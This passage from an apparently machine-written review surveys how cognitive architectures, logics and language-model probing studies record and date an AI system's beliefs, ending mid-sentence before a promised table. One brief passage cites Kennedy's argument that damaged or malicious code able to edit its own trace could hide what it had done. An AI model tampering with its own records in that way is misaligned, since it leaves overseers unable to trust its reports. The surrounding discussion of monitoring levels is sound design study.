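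Meta-AQUA, a system for understanding stories, links its entries into a graph of states and processes. In one example, the state "run out of gas" enables an inference, which results in the thought that somebody should have filled up when the tank was low. The links show which step led to which, so they can serve as the pedigree that McCarthy wanted. If Meta-AQUA fails to retrieve something from memory, it also adds the missing item to the graph and marks it as outside its current set of beliefs. This gives it a starting point for answering McCarthy's other question, "Why don't I believe p?"

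Meta-AQUA uses these graphs to learn from mistakes. It has a library of failure patterns, each linked to likely causes and a suitable way of learning. For example, if part of a graph matches the pattern for a novel situation, the system sets a goal to generalize the explanation that failed.

The robot control system CRAM has a scheme that could date beliefs directly. An event of memorizing can end a state in which the system didn't know something, and the time of that event would be when the new belief formed. But the paper that Nolte and colleagues reviewed, which several of them had written, describes the scheme without implementing it.

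### Storing everything or only what matters

Soar, one of the oldest cognitive architectures, can take a snapshot of its working memory, the information it is currently using, in every processing cycle. It saves space by recording only the changes from one snapshot to the next. Soar uses a cue to retrieve the most recent matching snapshot, and the cue can also specify things that must be absent. From any snapshot, Soar can step to the one before or after.

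The storeroom robot could use this to date its belief. It would look up the latest snapshot in which it was on duty and didn't have the belief, then step forward once, to 50. The method works only if the belief has stayed in working memory ever since. A belief moved to long-term memory is missing from the snapshots, although the robot still holds it.

Soar, too, deliberately leaves something out of its record. It doesn't store retrievals of old snapshots, because each snapshot would then contain earlier ones and grow extremely large. A Soar robot can remember at time 85 what it thought at time 50, but its stored snapshots won't show that it did so.

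Metacat, which solves letter puzzles, stores far less. Out of hundreds of events in a run, it keeps a few dozen that exceed some threshold of importance. For the puzzle "abc changes to abd, so what does xyz change to?", it might record the idea of replacing the rightmost letter with its successor, and then a "snag", because z has no successor. Nolte and colleagues found little information about how Metacat measures importance.

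This is enough for what Metacat has to do. Its predecessor, Copycat, would try the same failed idea again and again. When Metacat detects such repetition in its trace, it suppresses the ideas involved for a while and tries others. If it has to do this too often without making progress, it gives up on the puzzle.

A selective trace is riskier when nobody knows in advance what people will ask. At 50, the storeroom robot found the door locked for the third time in a row, and its expectation rose from 0.70 to 0.75. This didn't look important at the time, so a system like Metacat might not have recorded it, and then it couldn't answer the manager's question.

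### A separate monitor or a single process

In 54.1% of the architectures, one level does the ordinary thinking and a second monitors and controls it. Nearly a fifth use a single level for both. Few designers stated which model they followed, so one reviewer classified most of the systems from their descriptions.

MIDCA has two levels. Its ordinary level goes through six phases: perceive, interpret, evaluate, intend, plan and act. The trace records each phase's input and output. The monitoring level has the same six phases, but it perceives the latest part of the trace. If the trace violates an expectation, for example because planning produced no plan, the monitoring level sets a goal to correct the problem and plans how to do so. In the version that Nolte and colleagues describe, the ordinary level waits while the monitoring level works.

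Separating the levels leaves the monitor itself unmonitored. A third level could monitor it, but that level would then need a fourth. One architecture, SALS, stops at five levels. Another, by Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman, has two monitors that also monitor each other.

NARS avoids the series by using the same inference rules to reason about the storeroom and about itself. The rules apply only to what NARS can express in its own language. The rules and the routines that manage memory are fixed program code, which the system's reasoning can't change and mostly can't examine.

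The single process also leaves the trace less protected. Kennedy argues that a process must not be able to influence its own trace, since damaged or malicious code could otherwise hide what it had done. In NARS, records of past thoughts are ordinary beliefs that compete for space with all the others and can be revised, so later reasoning can alter what the system believes about its earlier reasoning.

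### Present and past selves

BICA, a family of brain-inspired architectures, organizes its records by point of view. It labels the current mental state "I-Now". After a significant event, or once enough time has passed, that state becomes "I-Past" and a new "I-Now" replaces it. Other labels cover imagined situations and other people. For example, "He-Now-She-Now" is the system's model of what he currently thinks she is aware of.

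This suits a system whose beliefs change. The storeroom robot could keep both a past self that didn't believe the storeroom was usually locked and a present self that does, without contradiction. With Majkić's Know predicate, by contrast, whatever the robot once knew still counts as true.

But BICA groups similar episodes together in memory instead of indexing them by physical time. This helps it find a relevant memory when it faces a similar situation. A robot built this way could report that it used to think otherwise, but it would also need to store clock times to report that it changed its mind at time 50.

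### What gains have researchers measured?

The most direct way to test a trace is to run the same system with and without it. Only six of the architectures, about 17%, had a quantitative test of this kind: ACT-R, AML11, BICA, CARINA, Meta-AQUA and MIDCA. All but ACT-R consistently did better with their traces than without them.

The review gives figures for FUNPRO, a tutoring system based on CARINA that recommends learning resources to students. The researchers made more of the resources unavailable in each successive session. In one comparison, 98% of the system's retrievals were valid when it traced its own memory events, compared with 71% when it didn't. These figures measure how well FUNPRO recommended resources. Even an incomplete or partly wrong trace might have helped, so the figures don't show how accurately FUNPRO could describe its own past thinking.

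Researchers let ACT-R, a long-established model of human thinking, store past episodes together with the strategy it had used and how well that strategy had worked. This generally worsened its performance on a problem-solving task, and helped only when the researchers randomized the problems or made them smaller.

For some systems, the comparison makes no sense. SCADS simulates how four- and five-year-olds discover better ways of adding numbers. In 5% of its runs it varies the steps of its method, and it uses traces of earlier runs to decide whether to keep a variation. Without the traces it probably couldn't learn at all. Its developers instead compared it with children and found that it discovered the same strategies.

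Nolte and colleagues found no experiment that compared traces from different architectures, so it is unknown whether Soar's nearly complete record is more useful than Metacat's selective one, or whether a separate monitor catches more errors than a single process does. Most of the tests also used very simple settings. MIDCA, for example, looked after plants on a ten-by-ten board in one experiment and controlled a light switch in another. Only one experiment took place in the real world, with a robot that played games about as complex as tic-tac-toe.

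## Inferring what one believes, used to believe and does not believe

The storeroom robot still needs a way to answer questions from its stored beliefs, their dates and the trace of its reasoning, and the procedure depends on the question. It may only need to search its memory to answer "Do I believe the storeroom is locked?" It needs old records to answer "Did I believe it last week?" and a record of its reasons to answer "Would I still believe it without the sensor?"

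### Do I believe p?

The simplest way for a program to infer whether it believes p is to search its memory for p. A program stores a finite number of sentences at any moment, so the search always ends. ALMA 2.0, a reasoning program that Goldberg and Perlis describe in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, does this, and its search also succeeds if it finds a sentence more general than p. If ALMA has stored "everything is on fire" and is then told that site 1 is on fire, the search succeeds, and ALMA can conclude that it agrees.

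But a search misses beliefs that follow from stored ones by one easy inference. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, give the example of someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs, and who therefore clearly believes that Fido is a dog.

Logicians distinguish explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds to be true, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. An agent that counted all its implicit beliefs as beliefs would be logically omniscient.

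Kaplan and Schubert's definition falls between these two. They give each agent a "belief machine" with two functions:

- **TELL(S, p)** gives the state that the machine enters if it receives the sentence p while in state S. The machine may reject p.
- **ASK(S, p)** returns "yes" or "no". The machine may make some inferences first, but it must answer in a finite time.

The agent believes p if ASK returns "yes", so a robot finds out whether it believes something by running its own question-answering routine. Kaplan and Schubert want ASK to cover only the inferences an agent makes effortlessly, which fits how people talk. Most people who can answer "Is Copenhagen north of Rome?" will say they have known the answer for a long time, though they may never have considered the question. If they have to think about whether 97 is prime, they will say they worked it out.

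This definition can change the date of a belief. Suppose the storeroom robot stores only its findings, and its ASK routine calculates the expectation e whenever someone asks whether the storeroom is usually locked. With a threshold of 0.75, ASK would have returned "yes" at any time from 50 onwards, but the manager first asked at 85. The robot has believed that the storeroom is usually locked since 50 by Kaplan and Schubert's definition, but only since 85, when it derived the conclusion, by NARS's standard. Either convention is reasonable, but the robot can't date its beliefs until the designer has chosen one.

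### Do I lack a belief about p?

A robot with a belief machine can run ASK on p and then on "not p". If both return "no", it has no opinion.

Sometimes an agent can also learn something about the world from its lack of a belief. In a puzzle by the AI researcher Robert Moore, someone reasons, "I don't know that I have a brother, so I don't have one." The inference is sensible because people who have brothers normally know it. Moore's autoepistemic logic, published in the 1980s, describes an ideal agent that reasons this way and has complete access to its own beliefs.

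The difficulty is that such reasoning is circular. What the agent believes depends on what it doesn't believe, and the reverse is also true. Moore dealt with this through a fixed-point definition, which tests a proposed set of beliefs as follows:

1. Start with the agent's premises.
2. Add "I believe p" for every sentence p in the proposed set, and "I don't believe p" for every sentence outside it.
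3. Derive everything that follows.

If the result is exactly the set one proposed, the set is stable, and an ideal agent could hold it.

Some premises allow more than one stable set. Suppose a robot has two rules about a spare key:

- If I don't believe the key is in the office, it is in the safe.
- If I don't believe the key is in the safe, it is in the office.

| Proposed beliefs | What follows about the key | Stable? |
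|---|---|---|
| It is in the office | It is in the office | Yes |
| It is in the safe | It is in the safe | Yes |
| Neither | It is in the office and in the safe | No |
| Both | Nothing | No |

The answer to "do I lack the belief that the key is in the safe?" is "yes" in one stable set and "no" in the other. A working robot has only one set of beliefs, so it can look up the answer, but nobody could predict that answer from the two rules alone.

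A belief in a stable set can also be its own only justification. The single premise "if I believe the storeroom is locked, then it is locked" has two stable sets. The robot believes the storeroom is locked in only one of them, and its only reason there is that it believes so. *Ideal Introspective Belief* (Konolige, 1992) separates the definition into assumptions about what the final set contains and principles that connect a sentence with statements about whether the agent can prove it. The paper then characterizes ideal reasoners partly by the smallest set of assumptions they can make. An agent that assumed as little as possible about its own beliefs would have no reason to adopt the self-justifying belief about the storeroom.

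Autoepistemic logic is also hard to run on a computer. To conclude that it doesn't believe p, the agent must show that p doesn't follow from everything else it believes, and in a language as rich as first-order logic no program can always do this. Goldberg and Perlis therefore have ALMA check only its current memory. ALMA may revise this conclusion if it later derives p. They consider this appropriate because a reasoner can't use a conclusion it hasn't reached.

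Majkić similarly keeps statements with Belnap's value "unknown" out of the robot's knowledge base until the robot learns something about them, and calls this rule the closed knowledge assumption. If the robot finds no entry for "room 14 is locked", it can report that it doesn't know, whereas under the closed-world assumption it would report that the room is not locked.

The closed knowledge assumption alone does not solve Moore's puzzle, because "I have a brother" remains unknown. To conclude that it has no brother, the robot needs the extra premise that it would know if it had one.

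### What did I believe at an earlier time?

Active logic, first called "step-logic", treats reasoning as something that takes time, whereas most logics describe the conclusions an agent would eventually reach and ignore when it reaches them. In Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, the reasoner has a clock that advances by one at every inference step. At step 5 it believes Now(5), and it applies its rules once to everything it believes. The results appear at step 6, together with Now(6). The reasoner carries over most of its other beliefs but drops Now(5). *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning* explains that by the time a reasoner knows the time is t, the time has already changed.

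In this logic, the reasoner always identifies what it doesn't know one step late. At step 6, for example, it notes what it didn't know at step 5. If it could add "I don't know p" to its beliefs at step 5, it would change the set of beliefs it was describing. There are also infinitely many sentences that it doesn't know, and it can hold only finitely many beliefs, so it considers only sentences that occur somewhere within its beliefs, for example as part of a rule.

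Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis programmed a version of Moore's puzzle in which this delay leads to a contradiction. The reasoner starts with three premises:

- My parents have two sons.
- If my parents have two sons, I have a brother.
- If I didn't know a moment ago that I have a brother, I don't have one.

If it starts at step 1, the next four steps are:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | From the first two premises, it concludes "I have a brother". It also notes "at step 1, I didn't know that I have a brother". |
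| 3 | From that note and the third premise, it concludes "I don't have a brother". It now believes both. |
| 4 | It notices the conflict and records that its beliefs at step 3 contained a direct contradiction. |
| 5 | Neither conclusion carries over. It derives "I have a brother" again from the first two premises, which it still believes. |

The false conclusion doesn't come back, because the reasoner has known about the brother since step 2 and the third premise no longer applies. Unlike in classical logic, the consequences of the contradiction could spread only one step at a time, so the reasoner had time to withdraw it.

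Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis put a time on contradictions and on notes about ignorance, though not on every conclusion. In this run, the note "at step 1, I didn't know that I have a brother" stays in memory, so at step 5 the reasoner can infer that it formed this belief after step 1.

The premises need careful wording. Suppose the third one said, "If it is now step x, then not having known at step x − 1 means that I have no brother." At step 2, the first half would hold for x = 2, so the reasoner could derive "if I didn't know at step 1, I have no brother". This sentence doesn't mention the current step, so the reasoner would keep it at later steps and repeatedly draw the false conclusion.

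Later versions of active logic keep a history of their reasoning. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* describes a working memory for current beliefs, whose contents move to a long-term record at the next step. The reasoner can therefore look up what it believed at any earlier step. Purang (2001), in *Alma/Carne*, used an earlier implementation to build a default reasoner and tested it successfully on many examples from the literature.

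ALMA 2.0 has a query for this purpose, which takes a sentence and a step number. It returns "yes", "no" or "unsure", with a reason. Goldberg and Perlis tried it on a case in which ALMA believes that all mollusks have shells, that cephalopods are mollusks, and that cephalopods have no shells. ALMA then learns that Steve is a cephalopod. It derives a contradiction and weakens its rule to "mollusks typically have shells". At each step, Goldberg and Perlis asked whether ALMA believed that Steve has a shell:

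| Step | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | It has found a contradiction and distrusts this belief |
| 5 | Yes and no | It has derived both sides again |
| 8 | No | It believes that Steve has no shell |

ALMA detected the second contradiction at step 6 and then distrusted both of its answers about step 5. The two plain "no" answers also differ in meaning, because ALMA had stopped trusting either side at step 3 but held a definite belief at step 8. Without the reasons, a user couldn't tell them apart.

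The date in ALMA's last reason is step 8, when it reinstated the belief. But ALMA had first concluded that Steve has no shell one step after learning he was a cephalopod. Like the storeroom robot, ALMA had gained, lost and regained a belief, so the latest date alone would be misleading.

A robot without a full history can sometimes rebuild an old belief state. It could start a fresh copy of its belief machine, use TELL to enter the inputs it had received by clock time 50, and then query it with ASK. If the program hasn't changed and always gives the same output for the same inputs, this exactly reproduces the robot's beliefs at time 50.

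The method is less safe when some inputs are missing. Kaplan and Schubert prove that one can simulate an agent from only some of its beliefs, without attributing any belief that it lacks, if its machine meets three conditions:

- Telling the machine something it already believes doesn't change what it believes.
- The machine could reach any of its possible sets of beliefs through a finite series of inputs that never makes it give up a belief.
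- The order of the inputs in such a series doesn't matter.

The storeroom robot can't meet all of these. A simulation that included only the locked closing at 10 would wrongly show the robot still believing at 20 that the storeroom is usually locked, when the unlocked closing had just made it give up that belief.

An agent's memory may not record its past beliefs even if it contains many dates. *Memory Management in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Pitoni, 2019) presents T-DLEK, a timed logic of explicit belief and knowledge. In T-DLEK, an agent keeps current beliefs in working memory and general rules in long-term memory, and each belief includes the time interval in which what it describes is true. The agent's mental operations change its working memory by accepting a perception, combining two beliefs, inferring a new belief from a rule, or cutting back a belief that conflicts with a new one.

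In Pitoni's example, someone marries at time 5, so the agent believes that this person is married from 6 onwards. When the person divorces at 8, the agent replaces that belief with "married from 6 to 8" and "divorced from 9 onwards".

If someone asks what the agent believed at time 7 about the person's status at time 10, the right answer is "married", but the agent has overwritten that belief. Although Pitoni introduces the times as the arrival times of beliefs, the formal definition gives the belief that p the same interval as p itself. The times therefore record when p holds, and T-DLEK would need a second date to answer questions about the agent's past beliefs.

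### Would I still believe p without this source?

When active logic finds two contradictory sentences, it withdraws both without investigating the premises that produced them. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in the late 1970s, can trace a belief back to its premises. The system represents each belief as a node and stores one or more justifications for it, each listing other nodes. A node is "in" if the system currently believes it and "out" if it doesn't. A belief that isn't a basic assumption stays in while at least one of its justifications holds.

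Here is a small network for the storeroom:

| Node | Justification |
|---|---|
| 1. The sensor's reading tonight is correct | Assumption |
| 2. The storeroom is locked tonight | Node 1 |
| 3. The goods are safe tonight | Node 2 |

Suppose an engineer reports that the sensor has jammed, and the robot marks node 1 as out. Node 2 has lost its only justification, so the system marks it as out, and then marks node 3 as out too. Beliefs that don't depend on the sensor stay as they were. The system keeps all three nodes and their justifications, so it can restore them quickly if the engineer was wrong.

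The robot can use the same procedure to test whether p depends on a source that it still trusts. It temporarily marks the source as out, updates the network and checks whether p is still in. If a guard had also tried the door and found it locked, node 2 would have a second justification and would stay in without the sensor.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from the 1980s, avoids this updating. It labels each belief with every minimal set of assumptions that supports it. With the guard's report, "the storeroom is locked tonight" has two such sets, one containing only the sensor's accuracy and the other only the guard's. To check whether the belief depends on the sensor, the system looks for a set that leaves the sensor out. However, the labels can become very large, since 20 assumptions have more than a million possible combinations.

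Both kinds of system must also rule out circular support. Suppose the guard never tried the door, and the logbook entry again only repeats what the robot said. If the network records where the entry came from, the robot's belief supports the entry and the entry supports the belief. When the robot withdraws the sensor's reading, it should drop both, because neither has any support except the other. If the network treats the logbook as an independent source, the robot will wrongly report that it would still believe the storeroom was locked.

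When some of the evidence for a belief is discarded, a belief that has a strength must be recalculated instead of simply marked "in" or "out". Suppose the robot suspects only the check at 80. Without it, the storeroom was locked at six of seven closings, which gives an expectation of 0.8125, so the robot would still believe that the storeroom is usually locked. If the sensor had jammed at 30, the robot would have to discard every check from then on. That would leave one locked closing and one unlocked, with an expectation of 0.5, which is too low to keep the belief. Both calculations need the original findings as well as the evidential base.

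These procedures show whether the robot's other recorded reasons are enough to support the belief. They can't show what would have happened if the source had never existed, since a robot without a sensor might have asked the guard to check more often.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis object to systems like Doyle's because the main reasoner waits while a separate device revises the beliefs. They argue that a system resolving a conflict about birds needs the same knowledge about birds that it uses for everything else, so a single process should both reason and revise beliefs. But they also say that withdrawing two contradictory sentences is not enough when the fault lies in the premises, and they hoped to add a way to trace those premises, as Doyle and de Kleer had done. The two approaches therefore work best together, with active logic supplying the times of beliefs and truth maintenance supplying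 the reasons for them.

### Is my belief changing as it should?

A robot may also need to check how a belief changes over time. Engineers often state requirements about behavior over time in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators F for "eventually" and G for "always". Ordinary LTL applies these operators to statements that are either true or false at each moment. The Subjective LTL of Herd and colleagues applies them to the opinions used in subjective logic, so a formula can describe how belief, disbelief and uncertainty should change. For example, a designer could require that whenever a car believes there is an obstacle ahead, it eventually believes that it is stopping.

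Take the formula F(usually locked). It asks whether the evidence ever becomes strong enough to support the statement that the storeroom is usually locked. The monitor combines the opinions from successive checks and stops as soon as the combined belief reaches a threshold. If it uses cumulative fusion, a rule that adds up separate evidence, and W = 2, the storeroom's values are:

| Clock time | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
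|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief b | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the formula is satisfied at 60. Later unlocked closings can't change this, because the formula requires only that the belief became strong at some point.

G(usually locked) holds if the evidence supports the statement throughout, so the designer must decide what counts as a failure. In their examples, Herd and colleagues count a failure whenever belief is below the threshold. The storeroom robot would fail this test at 10 because one check is too little evidence. They also describe a rule that counts a failure only when disbelief is strong. The robot's disbelief never exceeds 0.25, so it would not fail with a disbelief threshold of 0.5. The second rule is better for finding evidence against a belief, while the first is better for ensuring that a robot never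 acts on a poorly supported belief.

The rule for combining opinions also affects the dates. In one of Herd and colleagues' examples, an agent gradually becomes convinced that there is an obstacle ahead and then less so. Its belief first reaches 0.8 at step 55 of 80 under cumulative fusion, and earlier under two other rules. They made up these sequences to illustrate the method, so it is still unclear how well such monitors would work with the noisier beliefs of a real robot.

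### Answering from incomplete records

Robots often have to answer from records with gaps. If a robot has a record of lacking a belief and a later record of holding it, it must have formed the belief in between. If only the later record survives, the robot can say that it had first formed the belief by then, but not exactly when. Two records of holding a belief don't show that the robot held it throughout, because it may have lost the belief in between, as the storeroom robot did at 20.

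Suppose the robot's evidential base holds only the four newest check numbers, 5 to 8, and the robot has deleted its older findings and its trace. It still has the findings from times 50, 60, 70 and 80, all locked, so it can show that it has had supporting evidence since time 50.

Those four findings alone don't prove that the evidence was strong enough at 50. If the storeroom had been unlocked at all four earlier closings, the expectation at 50 would have been only 0.25. But the robot has also kept the belief's current truth value, f = 0.875 and c = 0.889, which stands for seven positive units of evidence out of eight. Four of the positive units came from the checks the robot still has, so the missing evidence must be three positive units and one negative. All of it must be older than 50, because the base keeps the newest numbers.

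If the robot also knows that it made one check at each closing, it can work out the possible expectations at earlier times:

| Clock time | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible expectations | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.5 or 0.833 | 0.625 or 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the evidence was too weak at time 40 but strong enough at time 50. The robot can't recover what it believed at time 10, because the one unlocked closing might have been the first or a later one. The same uncertainty affects times 20 and 30.

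The robot must also avoid treating a missing record as proof that it didn't hold a belief. *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) defines a predicate Bel(p, s), meaning that the agent believed p at time s. Except for the most recent step, Bel(p, s) is true only if the agent's beliefs still include a record that it believed p at s, and otherwise its negation is true. This is correct for an agent with a complete history. But if the storeroom robot had deleted the record of its belief at 10, the definition would make "I did not believe this at 10" true. A robot with gaps in its history should apply something like Majkić's closed knowledge assumption to its own past, and treat it as unknown whether it held a belief that it has no record of.

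The robot could therefore tell the manager, "My evidence was not strong enough at 40 but has been since 50. I can't tell whether I also believed this before 40." If it had lost the truth value too, it could say only that it has had some supporting evidence since 50 at the latest. If it has no trace, it should say "I have believed this since 50" only if it is designed to count a belief as held whenever ASK would return "yes".

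## Finding out when a neural network learned something

The storeroom robot could work out part of its history from a few surviving records. A language model has no such records, so anyone dating one of its beliefs has to show that the network holds the belief, and then find evidence of when it formed during training.

### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for beliefs inside the network. They want to find a representation of truth, which is a pattern in the activations that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Researchers usually search for such patterns with a probe, a simple classifier that receives the activations but not the sentence and predicts some piece of information from them.

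A pattern that a probe finds could easily stand for something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions, which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** On settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the pattern should mostly mark true sentences as true.
- **Coherence:** The marks should fit together. If the pattern marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false and a paraphrase as true.
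- **Uniformity:** The same pattern should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** The model should rely on the pattern. If researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" looks false to the model, its advice for a rainy day should get worse.

Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that judged common facts with over 80% accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is too weak a test because a pattern that represented "most Westerners believe this" might also pass it.

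Some researchers doubt that language models could have beliefs. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, since all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things, and a model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a given model may contain no pattern that meets their conditions for belief, in which case they think it would not be very useful to speak of its beliefs.

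Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four conditions. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern for truth seems to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. A model might therefore track the truth piecemeal, without any single pattern for belief. Some philosophers' accounts of belief allow this, because they don't require an internal representation. Herrmann and Levinstein keep the condition for practical reasons, since researchers need a pattern they can also read on subjects where they don't know the answer.

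They leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. Their conditions apply at a single moment, and a pattern can partly meet them, so training may strengthen a belief gradually. The belief's date would then depend on a threshold, as it did for the storeroom robot.

### Six stages of training on renamed people

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a model's activations show when it learned something. They needed a model whose training order they knew, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, by training it further on new data.

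Krasheninnikov and colleagues used data about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, such as "sjdhf", that could not have been in the model's earlier training data. They wrote four questions with answers about each person, for example about when the person was born. They then split the people into six groups and trained the model on each group's data five times before starting the next.

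They then asked the model about every name, using a question format it had not seen during fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations just before it would have answered. Averaging the activations over the names from each stage gave six points in a high-dimensional space, one per stage.

To look for an order among the points, they computed the direction from the stage 1 average to the stage 6 average. Along this direction, all six averages lay on a nearly straight line in the order of training. Stages 1 and 6 had to be in the right order because they defined the direction, but the four middle stages could have fallen in any order. The direction, computed from two training runs, also ordered the stages correctly in two other runs with different names. A direction computed from only stages 5 and 6 put the four earlier stages in order too, though directions computed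 from stages 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, put a few neighbouring stages in the wrong order.

Average activations can line up even when the activations for individual names overlap too much to tell apart. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore trained probes to decide which of two stages a name came from. Each probe multiplies every number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

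With so many weights, a probe could succeed by memorizing which names belonged to which stage. To rule this out, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the names from the two stages and tested it on the other 20%. In a version with two stages of 8,000 names each, the probe was trained on 6,400 names from each stage and tested on the other 1,600. The language model had seen all of these names in training, but the probe hadn't seen the test names, so it could succeed on them only by finding something that names from the same stage had in common.

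The probes distinguished stage 1 names from stage 6 names with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They were less accurate on neighbouring stages, especially early ones such as stages 1 and 2. On more natural data, with varied wording and phrases like "prickly cyan mouse" as names, they distinguished the first and last stages with about 80% accuracy.

A probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model itself can use the information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in the two-stage version by training the model to say which stage a name came from. On names left out of this training, it was right 79.8% of the time. The model can therefore learn to report the information, but nobody has shown that it ordinarily uses the information, which Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition would require.

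### What the signal measures

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained Llama on one of the six groups again in a seventh stage. That group's average moved to the most recent end of the line, wherever it had been before, and sometimes its neighbours moved with it and changed places. So the signal in Llama's activations doesn't mainly show when the model first learned a name. It resembles the creation time in NARS, which a revision also resets.

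Training longer on one stage, for 15 passes through the data instead of five, moved its average further towards the recent end. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference in training could make an old stage with heavy training look newer than a recent stage with little training.

Names the model had not yet seen lay at the opposite end of the line. From stage 4 on, this direction no longer separated the stage 1 names from unseen ones, though another direction did. Someone who reads only the first direction may therefore be unable to tell whether the model learned a name long ago or has never seen it.

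Recency and amount of training don't fully explain the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave the model 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together. The model had then seen every name equally recently, so a signal that tracked only recency should have vanished. But newly trained probes could tell stage 1 from stage 6 with about 63% accuracy, or about 60% for the natural data. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first few passes, after which it stayed roughly level. This also counts against the idea that the signal tracks the average time of all exposures, since the groups' averages would have kept converging. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open exactly what the signal means.

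The probes had identified when the model studied a name, but not when it learned a particular claim, such as that sjdhf was born in the first century BC. To test the latter, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in two training stages, with different questions in each, and trained probes to detect which stage had contained a given question. These probes reached only about 60% accuracy, and the signal disappeared completely after mixed training. If the model had learned a person's nationality in one stage and date of birth in the other, its activations would barely show which came first.

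### Ruling out simpler explanations

Probes might have succeeded for a simpler reason, such as recent training making activations larger or the model more confident. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 50% when they shuffled the labels, used a model without any fine-tuning, or mixed all six groups from the start. They also found a position in the question where the activations for early and late names were equally large, and a probe at that position was still about 70% accurate.

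They then controlled for six measures of the activations at once, including their size. They sorted the probe's training examples into bins with similar values on all six measures and kept equal numbers of early and late names in each bin. Because discarding data makes any probe worse, they compared this balanced probe with one trained on an equally small random sample. The balanced probe did worse than the random-sample probe at only two of the last ten positions. When they instead balanced seven measures of the model's immediate output, including its confidence, the balanced probe did worse at the same two positions, by a larger margin.

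Confidence seems to play some part. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues had the model write 20 continuations from each position and balanced how uncertain and varied these were, accuracy fell by several percentage points at most of the positions. Most of the signal remained, but they acknowledge that what remained might still reflect some kind of confidence that their measures missed.

The effect also appeared when the model was trained on each example only once. It appeared in three Qwen2.5 models too, and in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the study at 8 billion parameters, where probes reached about 85%. All the data were artificial, and each training stage contained one kind of material about people who appeared in no other stage. In ordinary training, the same person appears in many documents at different times, which should make it much harder to recover when the model learned about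 them.

### Traces of order in ordinary training

No other group seems to have repeated the experiment yet, but related studies have looked for traces of data order in ordinary training. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the initial phase in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text, usually presented in random order. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts that came later in this phase. The team tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, such a strong link between probability and order would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tries.

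However, the link is clear only across many texts. The probabilities of individual texts are noisy because some texts are easier to predict than others. The method can therefore show that one model derives from another, which was its purpose, but not when the model learned a particular fact.

A further difficulty is that tests run only at the end of training can hide forgetting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted single copies of documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2 models. Measurements during training showed that between 21% and 82% of a copy's peak effect survived to the end, with more surviving for later copies because less training followed them. At the end of training, however, early copies were about as detectable as late ones, so measurements taken only then would have suggested that the models had forgotten nothing.

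The final measurement hid this forgetting because the models' learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights, fell during training. The model had less time to forget a late copy, but that copy also changed the weights less. An observer with only the finished model couldn't separate the two effects. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the learning rate constant, which developers of large models generally don't do.

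It can be just as hard to say when a model lost a belief. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained one fact into a model and then ten more. The model could still answer questions about the first fact less than 10% of the time if they trained the later facts as repeated statements, compared with 44% to 48% if they used varied examples. But even after a model stopped answering questions about a fact correctly, it could still assign the statement a higher probability than before it learned the fact, so by that measure some of the belief remained.

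A designer could try to build dates into a model's weights. *Engram Injection* (2026) reports an attempt that attached an order tag to each stored fact, so that the model would prefer the old fact for earlier times and its replacement for later ones. With 25 pairs of facts, the model scored only 0.30 for preferring the new fact after the change when it had the tag alone. Adding a training objective that directly rewarded the right preference raised the score to 0.79, but the objective alone gave 0.82. Only two runs used the objective alone, so it is uncertain whether the tag helped at all.

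### Do models know their own training cutoff?

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Researchers can check this fact about the model's history, but it is much less precise than the date a belief formed. The cutoff limits how recent the events a model learns about can be, and doesn't show when the model learned about them. For example, a model may learn about the Battle of Hastings on the last day of its training.

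Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have predicted, and looked for dates after which their scores suddenly dropped. They compared these dates with the developers' stated cutoffs and with what the models reported when asked:

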